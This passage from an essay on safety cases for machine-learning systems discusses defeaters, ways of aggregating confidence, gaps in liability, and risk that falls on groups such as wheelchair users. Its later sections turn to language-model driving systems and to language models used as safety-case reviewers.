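One way to counter confirmation bias is to make the authors argue against themselves. In eliminative argumentation, a method that John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the authors list reasons why a claim might be false and then try to rule each one out. These reasons are called defeaters. For the claim that a car brakes for pedestrians, they might include:

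- The network misses people in reflective jackets, so the claim itself is false.
- The annotators missed some of the same people as the network, so the test results are wrong.
- The network finds people in single images but loses them when they move, so the results don't support the claim.

If seven of ten defeaters have been ruled out, the safety case reports "seven of ten". This is a count, not a probability, because the remaining three could be the ones that matter most.

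In Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's stricter approach, Assurance 2.0, the conclusion of each step in the argument should follow from the claims beneath it, with a stated justification. The people writing the safety case record the defeaters they considered, and stop when they can't think of any credible new information that would change the decision. They judge evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

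Suppose a detector that meets its target passes a daylight test 99 percent of the time, and one that falls short passes 90 percent of the time. If an assessor thought the two equally likely beforehand, a pass raises her confidence that the detector meets its target from 50 percent to only 52 percent. If the test were instead run on rainy nights, and a good detector passed 95 percent of the time and a bad one 5 percent, a pass would raise her confidence to 95 percent. Easy tests are therefore weak evidence, and a biased author is likely to choose them.

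But the people writing a safety case still have to think of the defeaters. A team that never considers reflective jackets won't list them, so the method also needs outside critics. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to set up the systems for regulating offshore oil and gas in Britain and Australia, says in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that this is why the regulators there put so much weight on challenging safety cases rigorously. But independence is not enough. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and the Nimrod Review criticised it for failing in that role. Haddon-Cave also cites evidence from an earlier rail inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

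In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) say that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor and that the worry about confirmation bias is credible. The admission is notable because all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, and Hawkins led the work on AMLAS. They add that most other safety activities are also unproven, because their effect is very hard to measure. For safety cases, researchers also lack public examples, shared data, control studies and funding.

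Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review for the British regulator that found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. But the review collected perceived benefits and did not show that accidents fell. Leveson's claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases is no better supported, since Wilkinson notes that she gives no source for it.

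Defeaters and outside critics are still worth using because the effort they take is small compared with the harm an accident can cause. But a regulator can't treat their use as proof that the safety case's authors have overcome their bias.

### Adding up confidence

Even an unbiased assessor has to decide how much doubt remains. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate it, and *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, by Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, describes one. In general, the analyst gives each piece of evidence a number, then combines the numbers up the argument tree to get one for the top claim.

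The simplest method is multiplication. If the top claim depends on 50 others and the analyst is 99 percent confident in each, the result is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. This can mislead for several reasons:

- Multiplication assumes that the doubts are independent. If all 50 claims depend on the same labels, they may be true or false together, and the right answer could be as high as 99 percent. If no two of them can be false at once, it is 50 percent.
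- The result depends on how the authors draw the tree. If they divide the same argument into 100 claims and give each 99 percent, confidence falls to 37 percent, although nothing about the car has changed.
- Leaving out a problem improves the score. If the analyst is only 50 percent confident that the car detects wheelchair users, deleting that branch doubles the confidence in the top claim.

Averaging has a different flaw, which is that a high average can hide a lack of confidence about one hazard. If an analyst is 99 percent confident that each of nine hazards is under control and has no confidence about the tenth, the average is 89 percent, but the claim that all ten are under control has no support.

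Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, examined twelve published methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which link probabilities in a diagram; six used theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief; and one used a weighted average. They were able to reproduce the method's own example for ten of the twelve. For nine, they found similar arguments that produced implausible results. Only two methods came with any empirical assessment. The rest relied mainly on examples in which the answer looked reasonable.

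Graydon and Holloway conclude that these quantitative methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system may enter service. That seems right, but it doesn't show that assessors do better without numbers. Someone who approves a system on judgement alone has also combined many doubts into one decision, and nobody else can check how. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might still beat the alternatives on average, although controlled experiments or historical studies would have to show it.

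Developers can avoid assuming independence by adding up the probabilities that each claim is false. If each of 50 claims has a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 50 percent, however the claims are related. This bound is valid but too weak to justify approval, and it doesn't account for anything missing from the tree. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* draws on a scale of uncertainty whose highest level is doubt about whether one understands the structure of the problem. At that level, nobody can produce a reliable number. A calculated confidence can therefore help developers find the weakest branch in a tree, but it shouldn't decide whether the system is approved.

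### Gaps in specification, responsibility and liability

In *Mind the gaps* (2020), Simon Burton and colleagues in engineering, philosophy and law identify three gaps that arise when a machine takes over decisions that used to need human judgement.

The "semantic gap" is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* attributes it to a complex and unpredictable environment, a complex system that interacts with people and other machines, and the transfer of decisions to a system that doesn't understand them as a person would. Traffic law can require a human driver to take care and leave the driver to work out what this means near a drunk man on the kerb. Engineers have to turn "take care" into a speed and a distance, or into training examples. Cruise's designers intended its cars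 to pull over after a side impact, but they didn't intend a car to do this with a woman trapped underneath it.

The second gap concerns moral responsibility. People are normally responsible for harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. A passenger in a driverless car has no control, and the engineers may not have foreseen the particular situation. The third gap concerns legal liability, because an injured pedestrian may have to prove negligence or a defect in a network that even its developers can't interpret. Blame can then fall on whoever was closest to the accident, as it did on Uber's safety driver in Tempe.

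Lawmakers can close much of the last two gaps by deciding in advance who is responsible for the system. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from many driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. Companies can also accept responsibility voluntarily, as the maker of the eye-screening device IDx-DR did.

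Deciding who pays doesn't tell the engineers what the car should do. A safety case can help if it openly lists the choices made, for example that the car passes people on the kerb at up to 30 km/h with a gap of 1.5 m. Regulators and pedestrians can then object to the rule before somebody gets hurt. The list will never be complete, but unwritten choices are much harder to challenge.

### Whose risk falls and whose rises

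A system can reduce total harm and still make some people less safe. Suppose that automated cars replaced all human drivers in a region, with these invented results:

| People killed each year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 20 |
| Pedestrians without wheelchairs | 36 | 24 |
| Wheelchair users | 4 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 52 |

Deaths fall by almost half, but twice as many wheelchair users die. Whether this is acceptable depends on the criterion:

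| Criterion | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average human driver | Met |
| As safe as a careful, competent driver | Not met if such drivers would kill 45 people |
| No group worse off | Not met |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Not met if a further safety measure is worth its cost |

The average-driver standard is the easiest to meet. The British Act sets a higher one, the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The last criterion comes from British health and safety law, under which a company must keep reducing a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a better camera would save five wheelchair users a year at modest cost, the company would have to fit it, even if its cars were already safer than the average human driver.

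Those who would judge the cars by the average can reply that 48 more people would die each year if regulators refused them, and that those people matter too. This is a strong argument against an outright ban, but regulators have other options. They can approve the cars on condition that the company fixes the problem by a set date, or keep the cars away from places that many wheelchair users visit until it does.

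A rule that no group may be worse off is also hard to check. If the true rate were still four deaths a year, chance alone would produce eight or more about one year in twenty. The insurers' study of Waymo had the same problem with cyclists. Regulators who want to protect small groups therefore have to require separate test results for each group before approval instead of waiting for deaths.

### General-purpose models in safety-critical roles

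The usual argument for approval assumes that developers know what the learned component is for, but a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can attempt almost any task described to it. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover much of what such a model can do only after training it, and that unexpected behaviour may appear only in use. Often there is also no agreed right answer to test against. Developers then argue that the model is no worse than the system it replaces, but that system may never have been formally certified.

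Researchers are already building driving systems on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and written instructions and produce driving actions and explanations in ordinary language. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety case for one of these systems, SimLingo, in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. Their main concern is that passengers can now give dangerous instructions. A car told to reverse could kill somebody if it obeyed without checking behind it.

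The RAISE method begins with a standard hazard analysis and adds a list of safe instructions with their expected results. The researchers consider nine situations, including crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. In each, the safety case has to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. The safety case follows two reusable argument patterns, and the researchers search the system's documents for evidence to support each claim.

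This is a sensible start on a hazard that earlier methods did not cover, but the safety case has a narrow basis. It applies only to a simulator, and one reason for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points in the simulator's scoring. The nine situations also describe what the car is doing, not what a passenger might say. After the hazard analysis, the procedure involves gathering evidence to support each claim but has no separate step for finding evidence against it, which is Leveson's concern.

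Coverage is the hardest of the three conditions to meet for such a system. A passenger with a vocabulary of only 500 words could form about 30 trillion five-word instructions. Most would be nonsense, but the rest are still too many to list, and the same instruction can be safe on an empty road and dangerous at a crossing. Developers who bought the underlying model may also be unable to inspect its training data, and so unable to tell whether it included their test scenes. They can reduce this problem by recording new scenes after the supplier has finished training, but they still won't know what the original data lacked.

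Developers can control changes to a supplier's model by running their own frozen copy or getting a contract that forbids changes without notice. They still won't know exactly how the supplier built it, so they have to test it more thoroughly themselves.

Limiting what a model can do during operation helps most, because it can reduce an open-ended task to a short list of options. For example, a car's language model could translate whatever a passenger says into one of 12 permitted requests, such as "stop at the next safe place". Conventional software would then decide whether the car may carry out the request. With nine driving situations, there are 108 combinations of request and situation, and engineers can specify the correct response to each. The model may still misunderstand the passenger, but the worst it can do is make a permitted request at the wrong time, which the software can refuse.

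This works only where the model's job is to interpret requests. SimLingo's model also monitors the road and drives, so a fixed list of requests does not prevent it from missing a pedestrian. That part of the task needs the same evidence as any other pedestrian detector, but even less is known about the training data. The three conditions can therefore hold for a general-purpose model in a narrow role, but nobody can show that they hold for every task it might attempt.

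### Language models as reviewers

Safety cases are often too long for people to review well. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Tired reviewers may check the presentation without getting to the argument.

The researchers therefore tested whether language models could help review safety cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and used these to write instructions for four models, which then reviewed safety cases and similar documents from healthcare, car-making and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models identified and described some real weaknesses, but their reviews also included made-up claims and advice too general to be useful. They concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

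Developers have since released much stronger models, so the ranking is out of date. The study also scored how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, but a regulator would want to know what share of serious flaws a model finds and how many it reports that don't exist. Researchers could measure this by taking sound safety cases, deleting a hazard from the text or swapping in the wrong test results, and counting how often human and machine reviewers detect the change.

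Other researchers use language models to write safety cases and to suggest defeaters. If the same model writes a case and reviews it, it may overlook the same hazard both times. Making the documents easier to write could also make them longer, and their length was one of Haddon-Cave's main complaints. A model that reads only the documents can detect that they omit fire suppression, but someone still has to inspect the aircraft to find out whether it has any.
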